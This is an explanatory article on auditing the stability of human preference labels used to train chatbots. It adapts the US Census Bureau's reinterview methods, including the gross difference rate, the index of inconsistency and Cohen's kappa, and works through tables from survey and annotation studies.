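# Auditing the stability of human feedback data by asking annotators again

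## Human feedback data and the practice of asking twice

Human feedback data are records of people's judgements about the output of AI systems. Companies use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to give the answers that people prefer. Usually a person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same request and picks one. A repeat audit tests how stable these choices are. The auditor gives a random subsample of the items to the same annotators again and counts how many choices change. Statistical offices have run this kind of check on censuses and surveys since the 1940s, and they call the second round a reinterview.

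### How a choice becomes training data

The standard training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide it into three stages. First, annotators pick the response they prefer from each pair. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

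In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they have stored about a user, participants saw a query with Response A and Response B side by side. They marked which one they would rather receive on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining their choice. If only the preferred side is kept, such an answer becomes a preference label, which is the recorded choice of one annotator on one comparison. A comparison is a prompt with two model responses.

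A reward model gives each response a score. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will choose one response over the other. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, and a lead of about 1.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The scores are then used in place of the annotators' judgments, so anything accidental in the labels can carry over into the language model.

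Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the signal when annotators disagree. Researchers have argued at length about the pooling, but they have paid much less attention to whether the individual answers are preferences in the first place. A single answer from each person is not enough to settle that question.

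### What one label leaves open

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit that the landlord is withholding. Response A lists five steps, starting with a formal letter. Response B gives the same advice at twice the length and in a warmer tone, and adds that going to court may cost more than the deposit is worth. Two annotators, Ana and Ben, compare the responses today, and both choose A. Ana wants instructions and would choose A 98 times out of 100. Ben likes A's brevity and B's warning, and which matters more to him varies from day to day, so he would choose A 50 times out of 100.

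The two records are identical and affect the reward model in the same way. If Ana and Ben were given the comparison again and each answered afresh, Ana would contradict herself about 4 times in 100 and Ben half the time. A single repeat proves little about either of them, because Ben will often give the same answer again by luck. The evidence comes from counting how many answers change over many repeated comparisons.

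Hiring more annotators does not solve this problem. Suppose two large pools of people judge the tenant's question. In the first pool, three quarters of the people always choose A and one quarter always choose B. In the second, each person chooses at random, with a 75 percent chance of picking A. Collecting one label per person gives a 75 to 25 split in both pools, so the reward model ends up with the same score gap, even though the first pool has two groups with firm, opposing preferences and the second has only people who lean mildly towards A. Asking everyone again reveals the difference, because nobody in the first pool changes their answer, while 37.5 percent of the second pool do.

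Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak but quantifiable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They are more worried about annotators who have no preference and answer because they have to, and about choices that follow surface features such as the order of presentation. They note that a dataset needs repeated items across sessions to test whether answers hold over time, and they urge the field to start building such diagnostics into its data.

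### The reinterview

A reinterview is a second interview of part of a survey's sample, conducted to measure the quality of the first. The US Census Bureau made reinterviews routine, though others had the idea too. *Measurement Error Studies at the National Center for Education Statistics* (Salvucci, Walter and colleagues, 1997) traces repeated measurement back to the early days of sample surveys and cites work that the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1946. In their 1951 paper *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, the Bureau's own statisticians acknowledged his pioneering role.

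*The 1950 Census and the Post-Enumeration Survey* (Pritzker and Sands, 1958) dates the Census Bureau's experiments with re-enumeration to 1945. The first large application came with the 1950 census, when, according to the Bureau's *About the 1950 Decennial Census*, interviewers went back to about 22,000 households. Pritzker and Sands report that the Bureau put accuracy well ahead of cost. It used about 250 superior interviewers, compared with 130,000 enumerators for the census, and spent roughly twenty times as much per case. The census had let one person answer for a whole household, but the check's interviewers generally asked each adult the income questions in person and in more detail.

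Pritzker and Sands estimate that a check of the whole country would have put about 40 percent of males and 25 percent of females aged fourteen and over in a different income class than the census did. Because the second interview could also be wrong, they treated each discrepancy as a difference between two enumerations rather than an error in the first.

The US Census Bureau has run a Content Reinterview Survey for every census since 1950, asking a sample of households census questions a second time. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, has had a reinterview programme since 1954.

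### Three purposes

Statisticians ask again for different reasons, and the reason dictates the design.

One purpose of a reinterview is to measure response variance, the extent to which a person's answer varies from one asking to the next. For this purpose, according to Salvucci and colleagues, the second interview must repeat the questions exactly, use the same mode (telephone if the first interview was by telephone), and leave any discrepancy unresolved. The second answer is not treated as more accurate than the first. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small study of this kind. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same stored response pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same side in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. A repeat audit of preference labels is this kind of reinterview on a larger scale and with a random sample.

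Another purpose is to measure response bias, which is error that pushes answers in one direction and does not average out. Repeating the first interview is useless for this because it would reproduce the bias. The second interview must be better, with more experienced interviewers, the best-informed respondent and probing questions. It often ends in reconciliation, where the interviewer shows the respondent both answers and asks which is correct. The 1950 check worked this way. Its interviewers usually carried a transcript of the census answers on income, with instructions not to look at it until they had obtained their own answers. The census tended to record lower incomes than the check. Among people whose income class differed, 60 percent of males and 65 percent of females had been in a lower class in the census.

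These designs conflict because a probing question differs from the original, and a respondent who has just discussed a discrepancy no longer gives an independent answer. The Current Population Survey once dealt with this by using the designs on separate households. *On the quality of reinterview data* (Biemer and Forsman, 1992) describes one subsample with reconciliation, to measure bias, and another without it, to measure variance.

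The remaining purpose of reinterview is to catch interviewers who invent interviews. Reinterview is the most commonly studied method of detecting them, according to *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program*. In the Current Population Survey, the reinterview programme now serves mainly to detect invented interviews and to check that interviewers follow procedure. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (2019) manual describes a second contact with about 3 percent of sample households a month. The reinterviewer checks whether an interviewer called, read out the questions and used a laptop. About 0.5 percent of interviewers turn out to have falsified data. The reinterviewer does not repeat the questions about work and unemployment, so the programme does not measure how stable those answers are.

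Some annotators click through without reading, which is the feedback-data equivalent of an invented interview. Researchers mostly look for them by means other than asking again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. This screening matters to a repeat audit because random clicking looks just like honest indecision. Counting how many answers change does not explain why they change. In *The 1992 Teacher Follow-Up Survey Reinterview and Extensive Reconciliation*, the Census Bureau conceded that response variance does little to show why answers are inconsistent, and it designed that reinterview to find the reasons.

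### Agreeing with oneself, agreeing with others, being right

Within-annotator agreement, which is how often the same annotator gives the same item the same label twice, is easy to confuse with between-annotator agreement, which is how often two annotators give the same item the same label. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people learning to recognise techniques of social influence in texts, reports both. The researchers measured between-annotator agreement by comparing labels across all annotators and texts, and within-annotator agreement by comparing each annotator's early and later labels for the same texts.

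Between-annotator agreement cannot stand in for within-annotator agreement, as the two imaginary pools show. Two people drawn at random from the same pool will agree 62.5 percent of the time, whether the pool has two fixed camps or only mild leanings. But within-annotator agreement is 100 percent in the first pool and 62.5 percent in the second. An AI company that saw only the between-annotator figure could not tell whether its annotators held opposed views, which might call for treating different users differently, or were all wavering, in which case there are no camps to serve.

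Stability is also separate from correctness. Salvucci and colleagues mention respondents who tend to leave interest on savings out of their reported income. Someone who does this can give the same wrong figure in spring and autumn, and their answers will appear perfectly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem in annotation. When instructions ask for the more "helpful" response, one annotator takes this to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be entirely consistent from week to week, but at least one of them is judging something the company did not ask about. Unstable annotators can also produce correct results as a group. An annotator who picks the more accurate of two responses three times in four is unstable, but the majority of enough such annotators will nearly always be right if their errors are independent.

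Psychologists who build tests use the related terms reliability and validity, but Salvucci and colleagues warn against equating these with low variance and low bias. Reliability and validity describe a measure across a population whose members differ, so neither applies to a single person's answer, whereas a survey statistician can speak of the bias in one person's reported income.

### A model that needs no true value

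A census mostly asks about facts, such as a respondent's age or whether they rent their house, that don't depend on what the interviewer writes down. There may be no such fact about a preference. When someone asks Ben which reply to the tenant he prefers, his answer may be all there is to know about his preference.

The contrast is one of degree. Pritzker and Sands listed among the assumptions of the 1950 check that every person has a true income, but they admitted to reservations about all of their assumptions. They knew of at least one case in which two income analysts, with all the facts and the same definitions, would disagree about the amount. Answers can also depend on how people see themselves. In the Census Bureau's *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report*, 1.0 percent of answers about sex differed between the census and the reinterview, compared with 6.0 percent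 of answers about race. In Puerto Rico, 22.2 percent of answers about race differed.

Measuring response variance, though, does not require a true value to exist. The Bureau's model dates from a 1964 paper by Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Leon Pritzker. Biemer's 2004 lecture, *Simple Response Variance*, explains it with their analogy of a coin. Each person in the population has a coin with its own probability of landing heads, and a flip of the coin determines the answer each time the person is asked a yes-or-no survey question. A coin that always lands the same way contributes no variance, and an even coin contributes the most. The simple response variance is the average over the population. Ana's 98 in 100 and Ben's 50 in 100 are probabilities of this kind, and the model does not require A to be the right choice. Biemer notes in a footnote that the model does not need a true value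 to exist.

Asking twice does require that the annotator have the same chance of giving each answer both times, and that the first answer not influence the second. Biemer notes that real reinterviews seldom meet these conditions, for instance because respondents remember what they said. This problem applies to preference labels as much as to census answers, but it concerns how the repeat is run, not whether preferences are facts.

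Later statisticians added a true value to the model. In the version that Biemer sets beside the original, each person truly belongs to one of two classes, and the chance of a false positive or a false negative determines the coin's probability. This lets statisticians express the bias of a survey estimate, which they can't do with the coins alone. For preference data, a true value is an extra assumption. It is reasonable when one response contains an arithmetic mistake and the other does not, but much harder to defend for the tenant's two replies.

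So the first purpose of the reinterview transfers to preference data far more easily than the second. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research finding that people construct preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations are salient when they are asked. A longer and more probing interview changes what is salient. If an interviewer took Ben through his two conflicting answers and he settled on B, she would have a third answer, perhaps a more considered one, but no independent record to check it against.

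## Response variance, the gross difference rate and the index of inconsistency

Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker defined measures of the randomness in people's answers that a statistical office can estimate from two rounds of answers. The gross difference rate, g, is the share of repeated items whose second answer differs from the first. Half of g estimates the simple response variance. Dividing that by the total variance of single answers gives the index of inconsistency. The division matters because the same g can give a low index or a very high one, depending on the total variance.

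### The variance of one answer

For a yes-or-no question, let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no. Person i answers 1 with probability Pᵢ each time an interviewer asks. In preference data, 1 can stand for "chose A", and the unit is one annotator judging one comparison, so each annotator has a separate probability for every pair of responses they judge.

The variance of an answer is its average squared distance from its mean, Pᵢ. An answer of 1 has probability Pᵢ and lies 1 − Pᵢ from the mean, while an answer of 0 has probability 1 − Pᵢ and lies Pᵢ from the mean. Weighting the two squared distances by their probabilities and adding them gives Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). On the tenant's question, Ana's variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a population of only Ana and Ben, the simple response variance is the mean of the two, 0.1348.

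Recorded answers also vary because people differ from one another. Let P be the mean of all the Pᵢ, which is the share of 1s to expect overall, and let Q be 1 − P. If an interviewer picks one person at random and asks once, the answer is 1 with probability P, so its total variance is PQ. That total splits exactly into two parts:

PQ = mean of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) + mean of (Pᵢ − P)²

The first part equals P minus the mean of Pᵢ², and the second equals the mean of Pᵢ² minus P². Adding them leaves P − P², which is PQ. Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker called the second part the sampling variance, because it depends on who happens to fall into the sample. The index of inconsistency is the first part as a share of the total:

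index = simple response variance / PQ

Ana and Ben have a P of 0.74 and a total variance of 0.1924. Their index is 0.1348 / 0.1924, or about 70 percent.

The index is zero when no annotator ever changes their answer, and 100 percent when all annotators have the same probability of giving each answer. The two imaginary pools are at these extremes. Both have a P of 0.75 and a total variance of 0.1875, but response variance makes up none of that total in the pool with fixed camps and all of it in the pool with a shared mild leaning. Yet only 37.5 percent of the people in the second pool change their answer when asked again. As Miller and Ennis (2001) point out in *Response Error Reinterview of the 1999-2000 Schools and Staffing Survey*, an index of 100 means that the two rounds match no better than chance, not that everyone switched.

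### Why half of g estimates the variance

Nobody can observe Pᵢ. A single round of answers estimates only P, and so the total variance.

A second round lets an auditor split that total into its two parts. If an annotator's two answers are independent and each is 1 with probability Pᵢ, they can differ in two ways, 1 then 0 or 0 then 1, each with probability Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). The chance of a changed answer is therefore 2Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), which is twice that annotator's variance. Averaged over the population, the expected value of the gross difference rate g is twice the simple response variance. An auditor can therefore estimate the simple response variance by halving the observed share of changed answers, without knowing any individual annotator's Pᵢ.

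The same expression also provides a check on an audit. Since 2Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) never exceeds one half, the expected g cannot exceed 50 percent if responses in the two rounds are independent and have the same probabilities Pᵢ. If a large audit finds a g above 50 percent, the likely cause is an error such as the codes for the two responses being swapped between rounds in the data file.

The argument depends on parallel measurements, meaning two rounds with the same error probabilities and independent errors. Biemer explains that if the error probabilities differ but the errors stay independent and the overall shares do not change, the estimated index is the average of the indexes for the two rounds. Hurried annotators in the second round would then make a careful first round look worse than it was. Errors that carry over from one round to the next usually lower g.

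### The two-by-two table

All the measures come from four counts. The layout below follows the U.S. Census Bureau's *Content Reinterview Survey* (1993), which evaluated the 1990 census.

| | First answer 1 | First answer 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer 1 | a | b | a + b |
| Second answer 0 | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

The share of 1s is p₁ = (a + c)/n in the first round and p₂ = (a + b)/n in the second. The shares of 0s are q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂. Then:

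g = (b + c)/n

net difference rate = p₁ − p₂ = (c − b)/n

index = g / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

The index is defined as g/2 divided by PQ, or g/(2PQ). An auditor could estimate PQ from the first round alone, as p₁q₁. The U.S. Census Bureau instead pairs each round's p with the other round's q, because the index is otherwise erratic when the two rounds have very different shares.

The index equals one minus Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance that people who work with annotated data often report. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two unrelated rounds with shares p₁ and p₂ would agree on p₁p₂ + q₁q₂ of the items, where q = 1 − p, and disagree on the remaining p₁q₂ + p₂q₁. One minus kappa is therefore the observed rate of change divided by the rate that chance would produce, which is the formula for the index. Biemer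 credits the proof to a 1999 paper by Hess, Singer and Bushery.

A kappa of 0.6 between an annotator's first and second labels corresponds to an index of 40 percent. This conversion does not apply to a kappa between different annotators.

The index can be read as a share of variance or as a comparison with chance. According to the 1993 report, the variance reading holds only if the second interview repeats the first under the same conditions. The comparison with chance makes sense even when the second interview is better than the first.

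### When changes cancel

The net difference rate measures how much the changes in annotators' answers alter the totals. If 125 annotators switch from A to B and another 125 switch from B to A, the totals stay the same and the net difference rate is zero, even though 250 annotators changed their answers.

The net difference rate has a different use in each kind of reinterview. When the second interview is accurate enough to count as the truth, the rate estimates the bias of the first. Biemer and Woltman, in *Estimating Reliability and Bias from Reinterviews*, add that second interviews often err in the same direction as the first, which makes the estimate too small. When the second interview is a plain repeat, the rate should be near zero, and the Census Bureau uses it to test whether the measurements were parallel. According to Posey, Unrath and colleagues (2023) in *2022 American Community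 Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*, if the rate differs significantly from zero, the Bureau now switches to an adjusted index that Flanagan developed in 2001.

Testing the net difference can reveal a badly designed repeat. Bushery, Schreiner and Sebron, in *Response Variance in the 1993-94 Schools and Staffing Survey*, examined 197 answer categories and subquestions from school administrators and found a significant net difference in 33 percent of them, where chance would have produced about 10 percent. One cause was that the shorter reinterview left out the original's opening questions about bachelor's degrees and began with the master's degree. Many administrators then gave the field they had earlier reported for their bachelor's degree as the field of their master's. The gross difference rate would have included these changes as inconsistent answers, although the shortened questionnaire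 had caused them.

### A rare answer

In 1997 the US government told its agencies to let people report more than one race. The Census Bureau tried the new question in 1998, in a rehearsal for the 2000 census, and a follow-up survey asked essentially the same question again. Biemer and Woltman matched 40,519 people in Sacramento, Columbia, South Carolina, and the rural counties around Columbia. Biemer reduced their answers to whether each person was reported under one race or several.

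| | Census: several races | Census: one race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up: several races | 429 | 956 | 1,385 |
| Follow-up: one race | 2,328 | 36,806 | 39,134 |
| Total | 2,757 | 37,762 | 40,519 |

The classification changed for 956 + 2,328 people, or 3,284, so the gross difference rate, g, is 8.1 percent. The corresponding 92 percent agreement makes the question look more reliable than it is, because few people were recorded under several races: 6.8 percent in the census and 3.4 percent in the follow-up. Two unrelated sets of answers with those shares would disagree about only 9.8 percent of people, since nearly everyone would fall under "one race" both times. Dividing 8.1 by 9.8 gives an index of inconsistency of 83 percent. Of the 2,757 people whom the census recorded under several races, 84 percent had a single race in the follow-up.

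The two surveys in this table collected answers differently. Most people filled in the census form themselves, while interviewers conducted the follow-up in person or by telephone. The net difference rate of 3.4 percentage points is also far too large to be chance, so the follow-up was not a clean repeat. Biemer's re-analysis, which gives each survey its own error rates, attributes much of the inconsistency to the follow-up. Even with these problems, the comparison with chance still shows that a census record of several races was a poor guide to what the follow-up would record for the same person.

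The Census Bureau's 2010 gross difference rates were 1.0 percent for sex and 6.0 percent for race, based on telephone reinterviews in which about 71 percent of the selected cases took part. Because the population divides almost evenly between male and female, chance alone would change about half of the answers on sex, so a rate of 1.0 percent means an index of only about 2 percent. The rate for race covers all the categories of that question, and converting it to an index requires knowing how many people chose each one. Without that index, the closeness of 6.0 to 8.1 doesn't show that the 2010 race question was only slightly steadier than the 1998 distinction.

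One question can have a higher g than another but a much lower index. Bushery and colleagues asked teachers twice whether they taught classes outside their main field. The answers changed for 9.8 percent of them, more than in the multiple-race table, but the index was 27 percent. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the teachers answered yes, so chance would have produced many more changes than it would for a rare answer.

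Rare labels occur in feedback data too. Suppose annotators flag 30 of 1,000 responses as unsafe in each of two rounds, and 40 of the 1,000 judgements change. Then 20 of the 30 original flags have disappeared, and the index of inconsistency is 69 percent, even though the gross difference rate is only 4 percent.

### Comparing groups

Miller and Ennis had the same problem when they looked for kinds of schools that found a question hard to answer. They fitted thousands of regression models to inconsistent answers and obtained 215 significant results, but many of these reflected only how common the answer was.

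One question asked whether a public school had special requirements for admission. Among high schools, 14.4 percent changed their answer, against 6.8 percent of other schools, but such requirements were also about twice as common among high schools. The indexes of inconsistency, which account for this, were 52 and 50 percent, too close to tell apart. On another question, about whether the school had introduced longer blocks of teaching time, the two groups differed on both measures. Among high schools, 9.0 percent changed their answer, against 19.6 percent of other schools, and the indexes were 18 and 41 percent.

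An AI company that compares two teams of annotators by how often they change their answers could mistake easier pairs for more careful work. If one team mostly judges pairs in which one response is plainly broken, and the other judges pairs of nearly equal responses, the first team will change fewer answers even if its members are no more careful. The index of inconsistency corrects for this only if the coding captures what makes the pairs lopsided, for example by recording a 1 when the annotator chooses the response that a separate test found to work.

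### What the 1 stands for

A preference label records which of two texts the annotator picked, and the auditor has to decide which text to code as 1, whereas a census question about sex or race comes with its categories.

In a hypothetical audit, annotators judge 1,000 comparisons twice, each between a response from a newer version of a chatbot and one from the older version. They change 250 of their choices, so the gross difference rate, g, is 25 percent. The newer version wins 800 comparisons in each round, with 125 changes in each direction.

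An auditor could name the responses by lot. Before the first round, a program draws which response will be A, and the response keeps that letter in both rounds wherever it appears on the screen. (Coding the position on the screen would be a blunder if the program reshuffled positions between rounds, because a perfectly stable annotator would seem to change half the time.) Alternatively, the auditor could write 1 whenever the annotator preferred the newer model. The same 2,000 choices then give these results:

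| Meaning of 1 | 1 both times | 1 only in first round | 1 only in second round | 0 both times | g | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the response named A by lot | 375 | 125 | 125 | 375 | 25% | 50% |
| Chose the newer model's response | 675 | 125 | 125 | 75 | 25% | 78% |

Coding choices by letter or by model does not affect g, because a changed choice counts as a change either way. The coding does affect how often two unrelated rounds would differ by chance. If letters are assigned at random, each letter wins about half the time, and two unrelated rounds would differ on about 50 percent of comparisons. If choices are coded by model and the newer model wins 80 percent of the time, two unrelated rounds would differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. A g of 25 percent therefore gives an index of 50 percent (25/50) when choices are coded by letter and 78 percent (25/32) when they are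 coded by model.

Both figures are correct but suit different uses. A reward model's input doesn't identify which model wrote each text, so coding by lot matches the information it starts with. But that coding also makes the index equal to 2g, which adds nothing to the count of changes. Coding by model is better for finding out whether a label reveals anything about a particular prompt beyond the newer model's general lead, and here it reveals rather little. The older model won 200 comparisons in the first round, but the second round reversed 125 of them, or 62.5 percent. It reversed only 125 of the newer model's 800 wins. A developer who searched the older model's 200 wins for prompts where the newer model had got worse would spend most of the time on cases that the same annotators would not confirm.

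The same g means a higher index when one model wins a larger majority of the comparisons. If the newer model won 60 percent of comparisons in each round, a g of 25 percent would mean an index of 52 percent. If it won about 85 percent, the same g would mean an index of 100 percent.

Coding responses at random also hides drift. Suppose that in 1,000 repeated comparisons, 175 choices move from the newer model to the older one and 75 move the other way. Coding by model gives a net difference rate of 10 percentage points, a clear sign that choices shifted between the rounds. Coding at random splits the changes about evenly between the two directions, so the net difference rate stays close to zero. An auditor who suspects that annotators have tired of long answers can make that drift visible by coding the longer response as 1.

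Readers therefore can't judge the data if an audit reports only "an index of 50 percent" or only "25 percent of labels changed". The audit needs to report g, the coding and the index together. Publishing the four counts as well takes almost no extra work and lets others recompute the measures.

### Low, moderate and high

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Content and Data Quality in Census 2000* (2004) gives the customary bands for the index of inconsistency, rating an index under 20 percent as low, one between 20 and 50 as moderate, and one over 50 as high. Bushery and colleagues describe these bands as "usually not a major problem", "somewhat problematic" and "very problematic".

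The upper boundary has a natural meaning, since above 50 percent more of the variation in the answers comes from response error than from differences between respondents. The lower one is convention, and the Bureau itself calls the whole scheme a general guideline. How much change each band allows depends on how evenly the answers split:

| Share of the more common answer | Index is low if g is under | Index is high if g is over |
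|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 16% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 4.8% |

The hypothetical audit is on the border between moderate and high inconsistency when coded at random, and well inside the high band when coded by model. Someone who reports the band without the coding can therefore pick whichever coding gives the result they want.

Survey questions often have a moderate or high index. Of the 77 questions that Bushery and colleagues evaluated in the teacher survey, 11 had a low index, 36 a moderate one and 30 a high one. Almost half of the questions to administrators had a high index, and nearly all of those asked for opinions or perceptions. A preference label is more like an opinion question than a question about someone's sex, so a high index in a repeat audit would not by itself be a reason to think that the annotators were careless.

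### Ties and rating scales

Many annotation tasks allow more than two answers. For questions of this kind, the Census Bureau computes an overall index, called the aggregate or L-fold index, by the same logic as with two answers. The overall g is the share of items whose category changed between rounds. Chance agreement is the sum, over all categories, of the category's share in the first round times its share in the second. The index is the overall g divided by one minus chance agreement. It equals the average of the indexes for the separate categories, weighted by each category's total variance.

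Ties are the simplest case. Suppose annotators may answer "A", "tie" or "B", and 1,000 repeated comparisons turn out as follows:

| | First answer A | First answer tie | First answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer A | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| Second answer tie | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Second answer B | 40 | 60 | 300 |

The answer changed in 320 comparisons, so the overall g is 32 percent. With shares of 40, 20 and 40 percent in both rounds, chance alone would change 64 percent of answers, so the index is 32/64, or 50 percent. When the answers are grouped as "tie" or "not tie", the index is 75 percent, so the annotators were much less consistent about what counts as a tie than about which response was better.

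Dropping every comparison with a tie in either round would leave 680 comparisons with 80 changes, and would lower g to 12 percent and the index to 24 percent. These figures would make the labels look more stable than they are, because ties tend to occur where people are unsure. The lower g is still useful because it counts only reversed preferences. If the company trains only on untied answers, the most informative count starts from the 800 comparisons that had a winner in the first round. In the second round, 80 of these had the opposite winner and 120 were ties, which would have been left out of the training data. A good audit report would include the full table of answers from both rounds.

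On a longer scale, the overall index counts a move from "A much better" to "A slightly better" as heavily as a move to "B much better", so scales with many steps tend to look unreliable. In the 1993–94 survey, school administrators used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much influence various groups had on school decisions. Every index that Bushery and colleagues could compute for these ratings lay between 64 and 87 percent, and on 27 of the items at least half of the administrators changed their rating.

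Merging categories is one remedy. Teachers in the same survey rated 14 matters, such as lateness and vandalism, as a serious, moderate or minor problem or no problem at all. When Bushery and colleagues reduced these answers to "problem" and "not a problem", the index for students' use of alcohol fell from 44 to 21 percent, but the index for disrespect towards teachers only fell from 51 to 49 percent. This suggests that teachers wavered over how serious the alcohol problem was, and over whether disrespect was a problem at all. Merging cannot raise g, but Bushery and colleagues warn that asking a question with two categories may not give answers as reliable as those obtained by merging four. Similarly, an auditor who merges a five-point preference scale into "A" and "B" learns how stable the merged labels are, but cannot assume that annotators offered only two options would have been as consistent.

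If the ratings are numerical quantities, such as a score from 1 to 10 for each response, the Bureau uses one minus the correlation between the two rounds. This gives small changes less weight than large ones. The result equals the index when both rounds have the same mean and variance, so the auditor has to compare those too. If every annotator scored every response one point lower the second time, the correlation would be 1 and the result would be 0, even though every score had changed.

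## How often annotators change their answers

The share of answers that annotators change when asked the same question again ranges from almost none on easy comparisons to about a third on hard ones. Few researchers have measured this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the Association for Computational Linguistics' archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported within-annotator agreement, more than half of them on machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough detail to work out the time between the two rounds, and in most of the others the annotators repeated the items in the same session. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 80,000 papers had no reason to report the measure, but 56 is still very few for a field that depends on labelled data.

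### Four labelling tasks, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own study, in which the same people labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave each of them 50 items from each of four tasks. In one task the annotators judged whether a text was offensive, and in another they judged whether a text's sentiment was positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task they decided whether an expression referred to anything, as "it" does in "it bit me" but not in "it is raining".

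| Task | Possible labels | Between-annotator agreement | Within-annotator agreement | Gross difference rate | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 51% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 30.8% | 46% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 27.4% | 41% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 19.5% | 39% |
| All tasks | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 25.8% | |

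The last column divides the gross difference rate in the column before it by the highest rate expected from two unrelated rounds with the same mix of labels. That maximum occurs when all labels are equally common, and it is one half with two labels and two thirds with three. Dividing by the maximum gives the lowest index of inconsistency that the data allow. All four tasks were therefore at least well into the Census Bureau's moderate band, and the judgements about offensive language were in the high band.

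Every annotator changed some answers, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people. The least consistent annotator repeated 67.5 percent of their labels and the most consistent repeated 81.5 percent. An earlier study of hate speech led by Abercrombie, which used the same recruitment site and a similar gap between rounds, found that annotators repeated 74.5 percent. The type of task mattered less than the researchers had expected. Annotators were least consistent about sentiment and most consistent about anaphora, although the researchers had predicted that people would be steadier on the social tasks, where they have opinions, than on the linguistic ones.

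Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the 25.8 percent is probably higher than a random sample from the same datasets would have produced. Dropout may have lowered the figure. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the first task completed both rounds of all four tasks, and those who left may have been less careful than those who stayed.

Annotators disagreed with one another on 33.3 percent of labels and changed their own answers on 25.8 percent when asked again. Because these rates are close, much of the apparent disagreement between annotators could come from individuals answering inconsistently.

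### Choosing between two chatbot responses

The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* most resembles an audit of preference labels. The ten participants who returned after three days changed their preferred response in 24 of 75 comparisons (32 percent). Strong preferences appeared more stable than weak ones. Participants kept 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9 percent) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6 percent).

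The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are steadier, though the idea is plausible. Even if all 75 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. The overall figure of 68 percent is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 57 to 77 percent under the same assumption. The real uncertainty is probably larger because all the answers came from only ten people.

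The 32 percent counted as inconsistent probably includes some ties. All 75 comparisons had a winner the first time, and the researchers counted a choice as consistent only if the same response won again. An annotator who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counted as inconsistent, despite not having come to prefer B. The share of outright reversals could be well below 32 percent.

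For each participant, the researchers produced 100 pairs of responses to the person's own past questions. One response in each pair drew on stored information about the person, and the other did not. A language model then picked the 15 pairs in which the stored information made the most substantial difference, and the participant judged those. Two responses can differ a great deal and still be about equally good, so large differences do not necessarily make choosing easier, even for people judging answers to their own questions. A reply that mentions the user's job may be more relevant but also slightly intrusive, and the user may weigh those considerations differently three days later.

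*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* treats the low figure for slight preferences as a reason to test its reward models only on the "much better" choices.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Larger studies of repeated choices between two options come from research on moral judgement. Participants read about two imaginary patients and decide which should receive the only available kidney. The task has the same form as preference labelling, and the harder cases have no agreed right answer, although the subject has little to do with chatbots.

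Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients, including six that were repeated in every session. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, more than 99 percent of answers to the easy comparisons favoured the same patient. The more popular patient in the contested comparisons received between 53 and 72 percent of answers.

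Individual participants were also much more consistent on the easy comparisons. On average, they gave their own most frequent answer at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 88 percent on the contested ones. Only five of the 52 participants always gave the same answer on each of the six comparisons. Misclicks explain little of this, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time. The changed answers were not hasty either, since on each contested comparison people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer than when they kept to it.

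Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with many more people, analysing 404 participants who had completed three to five sessions about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them each time to make repeats harder to recognise. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

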